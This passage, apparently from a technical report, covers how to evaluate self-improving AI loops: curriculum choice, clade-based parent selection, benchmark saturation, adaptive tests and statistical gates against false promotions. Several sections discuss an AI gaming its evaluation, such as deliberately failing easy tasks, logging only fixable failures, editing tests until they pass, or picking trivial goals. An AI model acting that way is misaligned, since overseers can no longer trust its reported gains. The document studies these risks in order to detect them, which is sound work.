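*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of a formula to choose the next challenge. The system, released in September, learns unfamiliar software by practising and keeping notes, without changing its model weights. An actor agent does the work and writes the notes. A verifier agent inspects the results without seeing the actor's reasoning or notes. A curriculum agent reads the notes and past outcomes, then decides what to practise next.

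Practice begins with a broad stage, in which the curriculum agent sets varied projects related to a target task and the actor works on up to four at once. When the target was to book railway seats, one project covered a single prerequisite. The actor had to watch a changing seat map and pick the first release with a suitable pair of seats. It misread some releases because the table's columns changed width whenever a seat became free. It then wrote in its notes that it had to locate the columns again after each change.

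The deep stage starts with an attempt at the target itself. After the verifier's verdict and an update to the notes, the curriculum agent either sets another practice project or sends the actor back to the target. Its instructions depend on the outcome:

- After a success, it should set more practice only if a contrasting or harder case could test an important belief that remains uncertain.
- After a failure, it should prefer practice that helps to tell apart the possible causes.
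- It should return to the target when no further practice has greater expected value than another attempt.

The stage ends if the actor succeeds at the target and does no further practice, but after any new practice it must attempt the target again. If the curriculum agent can find no useful practice after a failure, the actor makes one last attempt and the stage ends. The deep stage included five attempts and seven practice projects for a video-editing target, and three attempts and two projects for the railway booking.

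Here a model makes, in words, the value-of-computation comparison from the previous section. The instructions require the curriculum agent to judge expected value but not to give a number, so nobody can later check whether the practice delivered the value the agent predicted.

Practice appeared to help. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, the average score rose from 71.97 to 78.98. But only 41 of the 82 scores came from runs with practice, and Zhu and colleagues carried over the rest from the version without it. In at least one group of tasks, they gave extra practice only where the first score was below full marks. Tasks chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on a second run even without practice, so the gain may be overstated. On 40 randomly selected game-development tasks, adding accumulated experience raised quality scores by 3.4 to 4.0 points, depending on which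 model had built the original game. This is better evidence that practice helps, but neither result shows that the curriculum agent chose projects well, because no comparison system practised the same amount on randomly chosen projects.

### Why a version's present score is a poor guide

A system that keeps several versions of itself must also choose which one to build on. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues assumed that a better coder is also better at improving itself, since rewriting an agent's code is a coding task. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes that progress then depends on this link between the two abilities. The link can fail even in coding, because an agent could score well through shortcuts suited to the benchmark yet have a tangled codebase that its successors struggle to change.

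Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well a version's present score predicts what its descendants achieve. They borrow the biological term clade for a version together with all its descendants. A version's clade-metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Nobody knows that score in the middle of a search, so they estimate it as

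tasks solved by the whole clade ÷ tasks attempted by the whole clade.

Suppose version A has solved 30 of 50 bugs, and its two children have solved 11 of 25 and 10 of 25. Version B has solved 25 of 50, and its two children have solved 17 of 25 and 18 of 25. A's own score is higher, at 60% against 50%. But the search would favour building on B, because B's clade (B and its children) has solved 60 of 100 bugs, while A's has solved 51 of 100.

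The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks its next parent at random, with better odds for versions whose clades (the version and its descendants) have done well. The choice becomes less random as the budget runs down. A separate rule determines whether it creates a new version or tests an old one on one more task. Because testing proceeds one task at a time, a version that fails its first few tasks doesn't use up a full evaluation. The rule allows roughly N^0.6 versions after N tests, which is 16 after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

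To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared each version's estimate with the best score among its descendants in completed searches. They left the branch containing that best descendant out of the estimate, so that the estimate didn't use the score it was meant to predict. The correlation was 0.778 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.626 on Polyglot. Two earlier systems used guides based on present scores, and the correlations for those guides were 0.285 and 0.444 on SWE-bench and 0.383 and 0.274 on Polyglot. These figures give more weight to versions with more tests. Without the weighting, the estimate's lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.512 against 0.444, though its lead on Polyglot grows. A present score is therefore a weak guide but has some value, and it may be the only guide available for a version with no descendants yet.

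Better predictions led to only slightly better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, with the same starting agent and 800 tests each. The gap is two tasks, which could easily be chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, but some of that difference comes from running work in parallel rather than from better choices.

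A longer run gives stronger evidence that the improvement was real. After 8,000 tests on the full set of 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from another benchmark, not used in the search, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, a gain about two-thirds as large.

### Counting what it costs to finish

Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect clade measure would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, on the assumption that every modification costs the same. In practice, one promising version may need a single cheap test before anyone can adopt it, while another needs weeks of further work. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens*, an October paper on what they call speculative self-improvement, include this difference. Their system may build on a version before testing it fully, but may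 adopt only fully tested versions. It values each possible piece of work, whether an edit or a batch of tests, as

E[F(end) − F(now) − λ × cost − μ × time],

where F is the best gain so far among fully tested versions, and λ and μ convert cost and time into points. The value of a piece of work thus includes everything that might follow from it within the remaining budget. A version that looks excellent but would exhaust the budget before passing its tests is worth nothing.

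Suppose 20,000 tokens remain. Version A would probably gain six points but needs 30,000 tokens of testing, and version B would probably gain three points and needs 12,000. The system should work on B, even though A's likely gain is twice as large.

Xu and colleagues compared this method with one that scored each version by its apparent quality. On a battery-simulation task, valuing each version by the work that could follow from it raised the final gain by 1.32 percentage points and cut search costs by 7.4%. This directly supports considering more than a version's current quality, though only on one task.

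Their standard runs set both λ and μ to zero, so cost mattered only through a fixed spending limit. Such a limit steers the system away from work it can't finish, but the system may still choose work that isn't worth the money. To make it take cost into account when choosing work, people would have to set λ from the value of a point, as in the previous section.

### The equal-budget comparison

A loop can improve even if its choices are no better than random, because practice on almost anything may help. To test the choices, a tester has to hold everything else constant:

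1. Freeze one starting version, including its notes, tools, improver and gate, and make identical copies.
2. Give every copy the same total budget, and charge the effort of choosing to that budget.
3. Let the system choose its own challenges in one group of copies. In the others, use random choices, a fixed order, and choices by an expert in the work.
4. Switch off early stopping, so that every copy spends its whole budget.
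5. Score the final versions and the no-update baseline on held-out tasks whose mix people fixed in advance to match the real work.
6. Repeat each condition several times with fresh random seeds.

All the copies should choose from the same pool of challenges, which the next section explains how to build. If the system also invents challenges, the pool should include ones it invented in an earlier run. Otherwise the comparison can't separate skill at inventing from skill at choosing. The expert should see the same logs as the system and nothing from the held-out tasks.

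The base model a system starts from can change which way of choosing challenges scores higher. Zhao and colleagues report that their self-taught model, trained on puzzles it chose itself, scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best earlier model trained on problems that people had collected, but the two began from different base models. When the self-taught model started from the same base as the earlier one, it scored 46.8, below the model trained on human-chosen problems. Training budgets may have differed too, so even this second comparison doesn't settle which choices were better.

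All numbers in this full comparison for the bug-fixing agent are invented. Each copy has a budget of $6,000. The held-out set contains 1,000 bugs, 40% of them in large codebases, the same share as in the team's real work. Gains are in percentage points over the no-update baseline.

| Who chose the challenges | Gain in each of five runs | Average gain | Average gain on large codebases |
|---|---|---|---|
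| The system | 7, 9, 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Random draw | 5, 6, 3, 6, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Fixed order | 6, 7, 5, 7, 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Expert | 9, 10, 8, 9, 9 | 9 | 11 |

The system's choices beat random ones by three points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to five, so they probably helped. They beat a fixed order by two points, with an interval of about zero to four, so a fixed order might do as well and would be easier to check. The expert's one-point lead over the system could be due to chance. A single run of each condition could have hidden the system's advantage over random choice, because the system's worst run gained no more than the best random run.

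On large codebases, where the team has the most work, the system's choices worked no better than random ones. The average obscures this because the system did better on easier bugs. The expert did almost three times as well on large codebases, so the system neglected a skill it could have learned within the same budget.

An extra condition can show whether the system adapts its choices to its own results. The tester records the challenges the system chose in one run and gives them to a fresh copy in the same order. If the fresh copy gains as much, the list was good, and the team could reuse it without letting the system choose. If it gains much less, the system was probably responding usefully to what happened in its own run, though the tester needs several such pairs of runs to rule out luck.

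Twenty runs at $6,000 each cost $120,000, which many teams can't afford. Testing single decisions is cheaper. Xu and colleagues do this when they train their scoring model. They return to a saved state, force a different first step, continue under the same procedure, and compare the average results. A tester could do the same at ten or twenty points in one long run, giving one copy of the system its own choice and another copy a random one. The copies must run for several rounds so that slow benefits have time to appear.

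### Scoring the system's forecasts

The equal-budget comparison shows whether the system's choices were good on average, but not whether it had any basis for them. So before each round, the tester should ask the system how many points it expects to gain on the real work, both from that round and after several more. The tester then measures the gain on held-out tasks without showing the system the result.

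One suitable score is the average squared difference between forecast and result. Xu and colleagues train their scoring model similarly, by comparing its predictions with the gains that the search later achieved. They also keep failed work in the data. A tester should do the same, recording a gain of zero for any challenge the system abandons rather than leaving it out.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system forecasts gains of 4, 3, 3 and 2 points and the measured gains are 1, 2, 0 and 1. The squared errors are 9, 1, 9 and 1, an average of 5. The system forecast three times the total gain it got, and it did worse than a constant forecast of one point, which would have had an average squared error of 0.5. The comparison with a simple guess is necessary because measured gains are noisy, so even a perfect forecaster would have some error.

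If the tester scores forecasts only for the challenges the system chose, unbiased forecasts can look too optimistic. For example, if ten challenges would each gain two points, and the forecasts are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest forecast will average about 3.5 points. A system that picks that challenge will gain only two points, so its forecast will look inflated. To avoid this, the tester can ask for a forecast on every challenge and, every fifth round or so, assign one at random. The forecasts for the challenges assigned in those rounds are a fair sample of all the system's forecasts.

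A system can also forecast its gains accurately while choosing useless challenges. If it picks only challenges it has already mastered and predicts no gain, its forecasts will be nearly perfect. Evaluators should therefore report forecast scores alongside measured gains, never instead of them, especially if the system has information that it is being scored.

### Signs of poor choices

*Easy goals.* A system that sets its own challenges can raise its success rate by making them easier. The main sign is that success on chosen tasks rises while the held-out score stays flat. Chae and colleagues used a method that can detect this directly. They took 800 puzzles from different stages of training and had the trained and original models each attempt every puzzle eight times. They found that the later puzzles were harder. If the no-update baseline solves more of a system's later challenges than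 its earlier ones, the challenges have become easier, regardless of the system's own success rate.

Rewarding low success rates discourages trivial tasks, but a system can also earn that reward by making tasks obscure. A puzzle with pointless steps and confusing names may defeat the solver most of the time and earn a high reward, yet teach it nothing useful about real bugs. The held-out score will again stay flat, but this time the baseline will score lower on the later challenges, so someone has to read a sample of them.

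Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which RSIAgent practised document processing, conflicting information and saving its submissions, but never practised obtaining information that the user hadn't supplied, which the target tasks required. Its notes still contained a rule that treated a marker for missing data as a valid answer, and it followed that rule in later attempts. More varied practice would have helped only if some of it had tested that rule.

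The number of new skills or pages of notes is therefore poor evidence that a system chose useful challenges. RSIAgent's notes for the video-editing target grew from about 110 to 317 kilobytes during the deep stage, but their size doesn't show how much of the new material was useful. A better check is to remove the notes from one group of challenges and run the held-out tasks again. If the score doesn't fall, those challenges probably added nothing, unless other notes contain the same information.

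The learnability reward alone can make a system neglect a necessary skill that takes a lot of practice to learn. If the solver succeeds at a task 2% of the time, all eight attempts will fail 85% of the time, and the proposer will then get no reward. It will learn to propose other tasks, even if the team needs that skill more than any other. A reward for learning progress has the same weakness when early practice brings no visible gain.

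Skipping a skill that takes a long time to learn is sometimes the right choice, so the test needs a case with a known right answer. Suppose the pool includes a challenge to build a search index for large codebases. Building it takes three rounds and earns no points itself, but afterwards each round on large codebases gains three points instead of one. With ten rounds left, building the index yields 21 points in total, and skipping it yields 10. With four rounds left, the totals are 3 and 4. A good chooser should build the index in the first case and skip it in the second. A system that always skips it is neglecting groundwork, and one that always builds it is ignoring how many rounds are left.

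*Drift from the purpose.* Each new challenge may follow sensibly from the last while the series gradually moves away from the work people wanted done. The bug-fixing agent might improve its search tool, then the tool's speed, then the code that measures the speed. To detect this, people who don't know which round a challenge came from can label the kind of work it serves. If 80% of the early challenges concern bug repair but only 35% of the later ones do, the system should have to explain how the others will help with bug repair. A detour may be justified, as the search index was. The tester can allow a fixed number of rounds for it and then check whether the score on the original purpose has risen.

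RSIAgent has a partial safeguard, because its curriculum agent sees the original target whenever it chooses a challenge. The form-filling failure shows that this isn't enough, since practice can stay close to the subject of a target and still miss what the target requires. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained on its own puzzles wrote of an aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The passage appeared in the model's reasoning about a puzzle, and they do not show that it affected which puzzles the model proposed, so it is weak evidence of drift. They take it as a reason to keep people overseeing such systems, even when people no longer need to supply the tasks.

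## Building test tasks that keep pace with the system

A fixed test stops being useful once the system can solve nearly all of it. Suppose the bug-fixing agent solves 97% of its held-out bugs and ends its loop. The score would be the same whether nothing worth learning was left or the agent failed to find the harder work that remained. The test is also a poor measure of goal selection, because with only three points left to gain, good choices and random ones produce almost the same result.

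FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from very hard to nearly useless for measuring improvement in 14 months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems for the research organisation Epoch AI. When the set appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the set saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the later one comes from a corrected set of 43 problems. But a system that already scores 97.6% can gain at most 2.4 points on this test, however much it improves.

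### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone has observed. They measure this with an index,

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference.

The saturation index is close to 1 when the gap between the top models is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 scored 0.7 or more, the study's range for high or very high saturation.

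That count depends heavily on how they estimate the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. With 400 questions and top scores of 92% and 88%, the index is 0.84, but it would be 0.03 if all 400 questions counted. When they checked this choice, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, so "nearly half" is a rough figure. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) used a cruder criterion, whether any model family had reached 80% accuracy on a benchmark. It also found that about half of the benchmarks met its criterion (27 of 52), including nearly all those released before 2025.

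Keeping test questions secret doesn't seem to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference between public and private benchmarks, although only four of the benchmarks they studied were private. Secrecy can prevent cheating on a held-out test, but the test still becomes too easy. Larger tests were less saturated, and tests written by experts held up better than others of similar age.

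Models' scores can also cluster far below the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. Possible causes include noise, faulty questions and a weakness that all current models share, so a flat score at 60% doesn't prove that a system has nothing left to learn.

### Why tasks of middling difficulty reveal most

Psychologists who design examinations have a standard way to calculate how much each question reveals. The Rasch model, from 1960, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. The probability of success is

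p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the test-taker succeeds half the time. When ability is higher by 1, the success rate is 73%.

If a system has probability p of succeeding at a task, the result gives p(1 − p) units of information about its ability. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0475 when p is 0.95, because we learn little from an expected success. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.2 requires a total of 25.

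| Chance of success on each task | Information per task | Tasks needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | about 156 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | about 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 2,525 |

A percentage score near the top responds little to real improvement, though it can look precise because it varies little from one test to the next. A rise in ability of 0.4 lifts a score of 50% to about 60%, but a score of 95% only to about 96.6%. The table also shows that a tester needn't aim for exactly 50%, since any score between 20% and 80% keeps at least 64% of the maximum information.

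Adaptive testing chooses each task based on the agent's results so far in the test. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes how to do this for an agent whose developers keep changing it. The developers first estimate each task's difficulty from earlier runs. The test starts with a neutral guess at the agent's ability. It then gives the agent the task expected to reveal the most about an agent of that ability, updates the estimate from the result, and repeats until it has used a set number of tasks.

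The agent's raw success rate on those tasks is misleading, because a test that always picks tasks the agent has about an even chance of solving will produce a score near 50% for both weak and strong agents. The tester has to report the ability estimate instead, or use it to calculate what the agent would score on the full set.

A team that can renew its test tasks should use mostly adaptive frontier tasks, which are kept near the system's current limit. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that a new benchmark start with the best models scoring between 0.1% and 10%, so that it lasts. That suits a test that nobody will update. At a 1% success rate, though, each task gives as little information as it would at 99%, so such a test can't show whether the last round of self-improvement helped.

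The Rasch model describes ability with one number, which is a serious simplification for a system that is learning. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that language models differ systematically in which tasks suit them, and adds a term for how well each model matches each task. If the bug-fixing agent learns to navigate large codebases, bugs in those codebases become much easier for it, while other bugs stay about as hard as before. The tester should estimate ability separately for each kind of bug, because an average across all of them would hide where the agent improved.

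### Building and renewing the set

Real work is the best source of test tasks, but a fast self-improvement loop can use up hard tasks sooner than people can supply them. Easy and medium tasks are fairly simple to replace because many people can write and check them (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026).

*BenchEvolver* (2026) generates harder tasks from ones that models already solve. It changes a coding problem's reference solution until the old method no longer works, and only then writes the new problem statement and tests. A language model judged 97.7% of the resulting problems valid, compared with 79.3% for a simpler method that wrote the problem first, though its judgements are less reliable than a careful human check. The equivalent for the bug-fixing agent is to insert a bug into working code, so that the original code is a known repair.

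Another option is a task with no top score, such as making a program run faster. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends such tasks as tests that stay useful after AI passes the best human result.

Next, the tester must check that each task can be solved and graded. *BenchEvolver* compares its reference solution with a slow brute-force program and a separate set of answers, both produced from the problem statement alone. If they disagree, something is wrong with the statement or the solution. Expert review alone can miss many errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed an error rate of 10% across the three easier tiers and called this conservative. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. On Tier 4, the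 update corrected 12 problems and removed seven.

Faulty tasks distort results more as a system improves, because they make up a larger share of its failures. Suppose five of 100 bugs have tests that reject every correct repair, and the agent solves 90 of the other 95. Half of its ten failures then come from faulty tests. If the tester replaces the solved bugs and keeps the failures, faulty tasks will build up with each replacement, and an agent that sensibly gives up on them will seem to have stopped too early.

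The third step is to calibrate difficulty. *BenchEvolver* gives several models four attempts at each new problem and uses their average success rate. It leaves Anthropic's Claude models out of this panel because they scored slightly lower, and the search might have produced problems that exploited weaknesses peculiar to Claude. The same could happen if a tester calibrated tasks only on the system under test. Choosing bugs because the agent failed to fix them can also inflate later measured gains, as it may have done for RSIAgent. An agent with an even chance of fixing a bug will fail all four attempts one time in 16, so the tester should estimate difficulty from new attempts after selecting the bugs.

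The method restored a useful spread of scores. Leading models averaged more than 90% on the original benchmark, LiveCodeBench, but scored between 27.5% and 62.6% on a 91-problem set that combined evolved problems with hard problems from the original.

Fourth, the tester sets aside anchor tasks that stay the same in every edition of the test, so that scores remain comparable as the other tasks change. Suppose the agent solves 50% of both the anchor tasks and the frontier tasks before round 1. After round 20, it solves 73% of the anchors but still 50% of the frontier tasks, which have become harder. On the Rasch scale, the agent's ability and the difficulty of the frontier tasks have both risen by 1. The no-update baseline should therefore solve about 27% of the new frontier tasks. If it solves 45%, the new tasks are barely harder than the old ones, and the agent's gain on the anchors may reflect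 familiarity with those bugs.

Anchors also become too easy, so they should range from bugs that the starting version always fixes to bugs that no current system can fix. The easy ones also show whether the agent has lost an old skill. The tester should add new anchors while the old ones are still informative, so that the same versions attempt both sets and results from both can be placed on the same scale.

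The remaining tasks then need regular updates. Akhtar and colleagues advise setting the rules for revising and retiring tasks when building the test. One such rule would be to replace a frontier task once the agent's estimated chance of solving it passes 80%. But the tasks must not change during a comparison. An incumbent and its candidate should face the same version of the test, and so should every copy in the equal-budget comparison, or some copies will get easier tasks than others.

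The no-update baseline's scores can also be used to correct for changes in difficulty between editions. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes subtracting the change in a frozen control's score from the change in the revised system's score. If the agent goes from 50% to 58% between editions and the frozen copy goes from 50% to 53%, the tasks became easier, and the agent improved by five points rather than eight. Chojecki tried the wider framework only on synthetic data, but this correction is a standard statistical method.

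Finally, the people and programs that write and grade the tasks should be independent of the system under test. FrontierMath had a weakness here, because OpenAI funded it and could see many of the problems its models would face, along with the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4. The available scores show no sign that this access helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI could make this comparison because it had withheld 20 problems from OpenAI, but with so few problems, the comparison could detect only a large advantage.

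### Tasks with a known right decision

The benchmarks above measure ability, so their builders try to remove all unsolvable tasks. A test of judgement needs some unsolvable tasks, along with others where the tester knows in advance whether more work would be worthwhile. Testers should exclude both kinds from the ability score. The examples below are invented designs for the bug-fixing agent.

The first is a family of tasks whose gains end at a known round. The tester writes a fictional programming library with twelve undocumented rules and arranges the practice so that each round can reveal at most three, which leaves nothing to learn after round 4. A tenth of the bugs should be solvable only by luck, so that the score levels off near 90% and the system can't rely on a perfect score to tell it has finished. A good system notices within a round or two that the gains have ended, and stops or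 turns to other work. A bad one keeps practising and treats random rises in its score as progress, or quits after round 2 with half the rules unlearned. The number of rules should vary between versions of the task, because otherwise a system could learn to stop at round 4.

Tasks that can't be solved have to be built differently. For example, two of the project's tests might require different outputs for the same input, so that no repair can pass both. A good system finds the contradiction, reports it and moves on, rather than spending the rest of its budget on the bug or editing the tests until they pass. Each impossible bug should be paired with a similar one that can be solved, to catch a system that gives up whenever a bug looks hard.

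A task meant to be impossible has to be designed that way, because repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Epoch AI picked ten FrontierMath problems that GPT-5 had failed in all of 32 runs, then ran it 100 more times on each without one success. Epoch AI pointed out that even these results can't show whether a problem is impossible for the model or just unlikely to be solved. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. The probability that it would fail all 132 attempts is about 88%.

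Open research problems have the same limitation. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove 68 unsolved conjectures. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% and the others resolved none. These problems leave AIs plenty of room to improve, but nobody knows which ones an AI could resolve for $300. A tester therefore can't mark a decision to give up as right or wrong.

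Some tasks are solvable but worthless. For example, the agent might halve the running time of a monthly report that nobody has opened for a year, according to the usage logs. Progress would be quick and easy to measure. A good system reads the logs and skips the task. The main risk with a system that follows learning progress is that it will choose such a task because its score rises fast. To check that the agent isn't just avoiding reports, the tester gives another copy of the agent the same task with logs that record 500 readers a day. A good system should take on that version. The test is fair only if the agent can see the facts that make the work worthless.

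The last kind of task hides a late gain behind an apparent plateau. In a real example from *Sage-Evolve-Preview*, a loop that saw only its total score got stuck. A closer look at the same results showed that the model's answers were too long and were being cut off. The loop could also move to harder or related tasks when it stalled. With these changes of measure, the best version from each run averaged 73.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for loops that saw only the total. Picking the best version probably adds some luck to both figures, but the runs used similar amounts of training data. The paper also cites a study of 1,338 runs in which agents carried out experiments well but rarely reconsidered their strategy at a plateau.

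A tester could build a similar trap by giving the bug-fixing agent a length limit that silently cuts off its longer repairs. The total score stays at 60%, and the logs contain repairs that end in the middle of a line. A good system examines its failures before it stops, finds the cause and starts improving again. A bad system either stops as soon as the score levels off or runs ten more rounds of nearly identical changes.

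If the logs contained no clue, stopping might be the right decision. Suppose one flat family in ten has a hidden gain of 12 units, and finding it takes three rounds at 1.5 units each. Continuing then uses 4.5 units for an expected gain of 1.2, so the system should stop. If half of the flat families have such a gain, the expected gain is 6 and the system should continue. The right decision therefore depends on the share of families with hidden gains. That share should match the tester's best estimate for real work, because a test full of hidden gains would reward a system for never stopping.

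### Objections to a moving test

A test that gets harder with every improvement hides progress if the tester reports only the success rate on frontier tasks. Anchors and a common ability scale solve most of this problem, and they can make a change in the pace of progress easier to see. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many benchmarks into one capability score. In simulated data, its method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. Real data will be messier, partly because developers can tune models to particular benchmarks.

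The objection that generated tasks inherit the generator's blind spots is harder to answer. *BenchEvolver* provides some evidence against the strongest version of it. Every model that generated problems scored lower on its own evolved problems than on the originals, so a generator isn't limited to problems it can already solve reliably. Training a small model on a mix of original and evolved problems also raised its scores on two held-out sets by 8.7 and 8.3 points, compared with roughly 5 and 6 points for the originals alone, so what it learned from the evolved problems was useful beyond them. But the evolved problems all descended from problems that people had written, and a generator can't be expected to produce a kind of bug that it has never encountered. The best check is a steady supply of real bugs that users reported after the generator was built. If a new version of the agent gains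 ten points on generated bugs and none on the reported ones, the generator is missing something important.

A system that influences its tasks can shape its own score. In an adaptive test, an agent that failed easy bugs on purpose at the start would get a low ability estimate, and could later appear to improve just by trying. If the generator works from the agent's logged failures, the agent could log only the ones it can soon fix. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* guards against part of this by keeping the evaluator and the original benchmark outside the loop's control, although the loop still selects which extra tasks to add. A tester can go further by drawing a fixed share of every edition, perhaps a third, at random from real bugs, regardless of the agent's results. As with easy goals, a gain that appears on the adaptive tasks but not on the random share shouldn't count until someone has ruled out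 the agent's influence over its tasks as the cause.

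## Telling from noisy scores that worthwhile gains have ended

A loop's scores reflect both real improvement and luck, so a run of lucky results looks like progress. A tester should therefore check that the gains a loop has already accepted are real before judging whether further gains would be worth the resources they would take.

### How a reused test set promotes false improvements

Suppose, as in the first section's coin-toss example, that new instruction pages make no difference and that eleven of the gate's 100 bugs change result by chance. A greedy gate will accept half of these useless pages.

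A false promotion is an accepted change that brings no real improvement. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, trace false promotions to three causes. One is picking the best of several candidates. If the improver offers eight useless pages and the comparisons are independent, at least one will outscore the incumbent 99.6% of the time. Another is repeating the test over many rounds. Even a stricter gate that accepts a useless page only 5% of the time has an 87% chance of accepting at least one in 40 rounds.

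The remaining cause, adaptation to the test, is the hardest to correct. The improver learns from earlier scores which edits did well on these 100 bugs and writes its next candidates accordingly. Standard significance tests assume nobody used the test tasks to design the candidate, so their error rates no longer hold.

*PACE* measured the damage noisy scores cause in a simple loop that edits an agent's prompt. The agents used small Qwen2.5 models, and a gate tested each edit on 40 problems to decide whether to keep it. When results varied at random and no large improvement was available, a greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72–100% of the accepted edits showed no gain. The weakest agent ended 4.9 points worse than it started.

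### Testing one acceptance at a time

PACE's own gate treats each comparison as a series of bets. It ignores tasks that both versions solve or both fail. The evidence for the candidate starts at 1. In the standard setting, the gate multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate solves a task and by 0.5 when only the incumbent does. The gate accepts the candidate if the evidence reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

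If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the running total of evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often someone checks it. The gate can therefore stop testing as soon as the total reaches 20, whereas an ordinary significance test produces more false positives if someone checks it repeatedly and stops at the first good result.

In the first section's example, the new page had seven wins and four losses, so the evidence ends at 1.5⁷ × 0.5⁴, or about 1.07. Even if all seven wins came first, the evidence would peak at about 17, so PACE's gate would reject the page that the greedy gate accepted.

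A second experiment started each agent with a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. Of the changes the greedy gate accepted, 30–42% were false improvements. PACE's gate accepted only the real improvement in all five runs, and it needed about 18% fewer evaluations.

But the gate can miss small gains. In a test where removing a milder instruction was worth about 18 points, *PACE* reports an average gain of 14 points with its gate and 18 with the greedy one. This is partly because, with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, the evidence tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ. A candidate that wins 60% of them is an improvement, but the evidence for it will usually shrink. Smaller bets reduce this problem but delay the decision.

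No gate can detect small gains with few tasks. If the two versions differ on 11% of tasks, a standard paired test at the 5% level needs about 750 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gain. Detecting a one-point gain with the same probability takes about 6,800 tasks.

PACE's 5% limit on false promotions also applies to each candidate separately, so it could still promote an average of two out of 40 useless candidates. Its proof doesn't account for the improver adapting to a reused test, although few false promotions occurred in the experiments.

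### A guarantee for the whole run

REUSE, which Sun and colleagues released in September, covers every acceptance in a run. It uses one fixed test set but reports to the improver only which candidate the gate accepted, if any. The improver receives no scores or task results from that set, though it can learn freely from separate development tasks.

With so little feedback, there are only so many ways in which the test set can influence later candidates. If the improver offers one candidate a round, three acceptances can fall among the first 19 rounds in 969 ways. Once one of these histories is fixed, the next candidate doesn't depend on the test tasks in any other way, so an ordinary paired test is valid for that history. REUSE makes the tests strict enough to cover all the possible histories together. With a total error allowance of α, K candidates a round and p acceptances before round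 t, each comparison gets an allowance of

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the p acceptances could fall among the earlier rounds.

This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change in the run is a real improvement. For the guarantee to hold, the test set must be a random sample of the real work and must not have been used in development, and the improver must get no information about it beyond the gate's decisions.

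With α = 0.05 and one candidate a round, the allowance falls from 0.0125 in round 1 to about six in a billion in round 20 after three acceptances. In the experiments, REUSE used half of each allowance to decide whether to accept a candidate and half to estimate a minimum size for the gain. With this split, a candidate could pass in round 1 with eight wins and no losses, but in round 20 it would need 29 wins and no losses, for which a gate with 100 bugs is far too small.

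Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a loop in which a language model adjusted a program that predicts forest cover from map data. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals a round. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives totals over 30 runs with a test set of 2,000 examples. The numbers of accepted changes are approximate.

| Gate | Changes accepted | False promotions | Final real improvement (points) |
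|---|---|---|---|
| Population search | 429 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Best candidate of the round | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate, similar to PACE | 192 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Error allowance split evenly over all comparisons | 39 | 0 | 2.35 |
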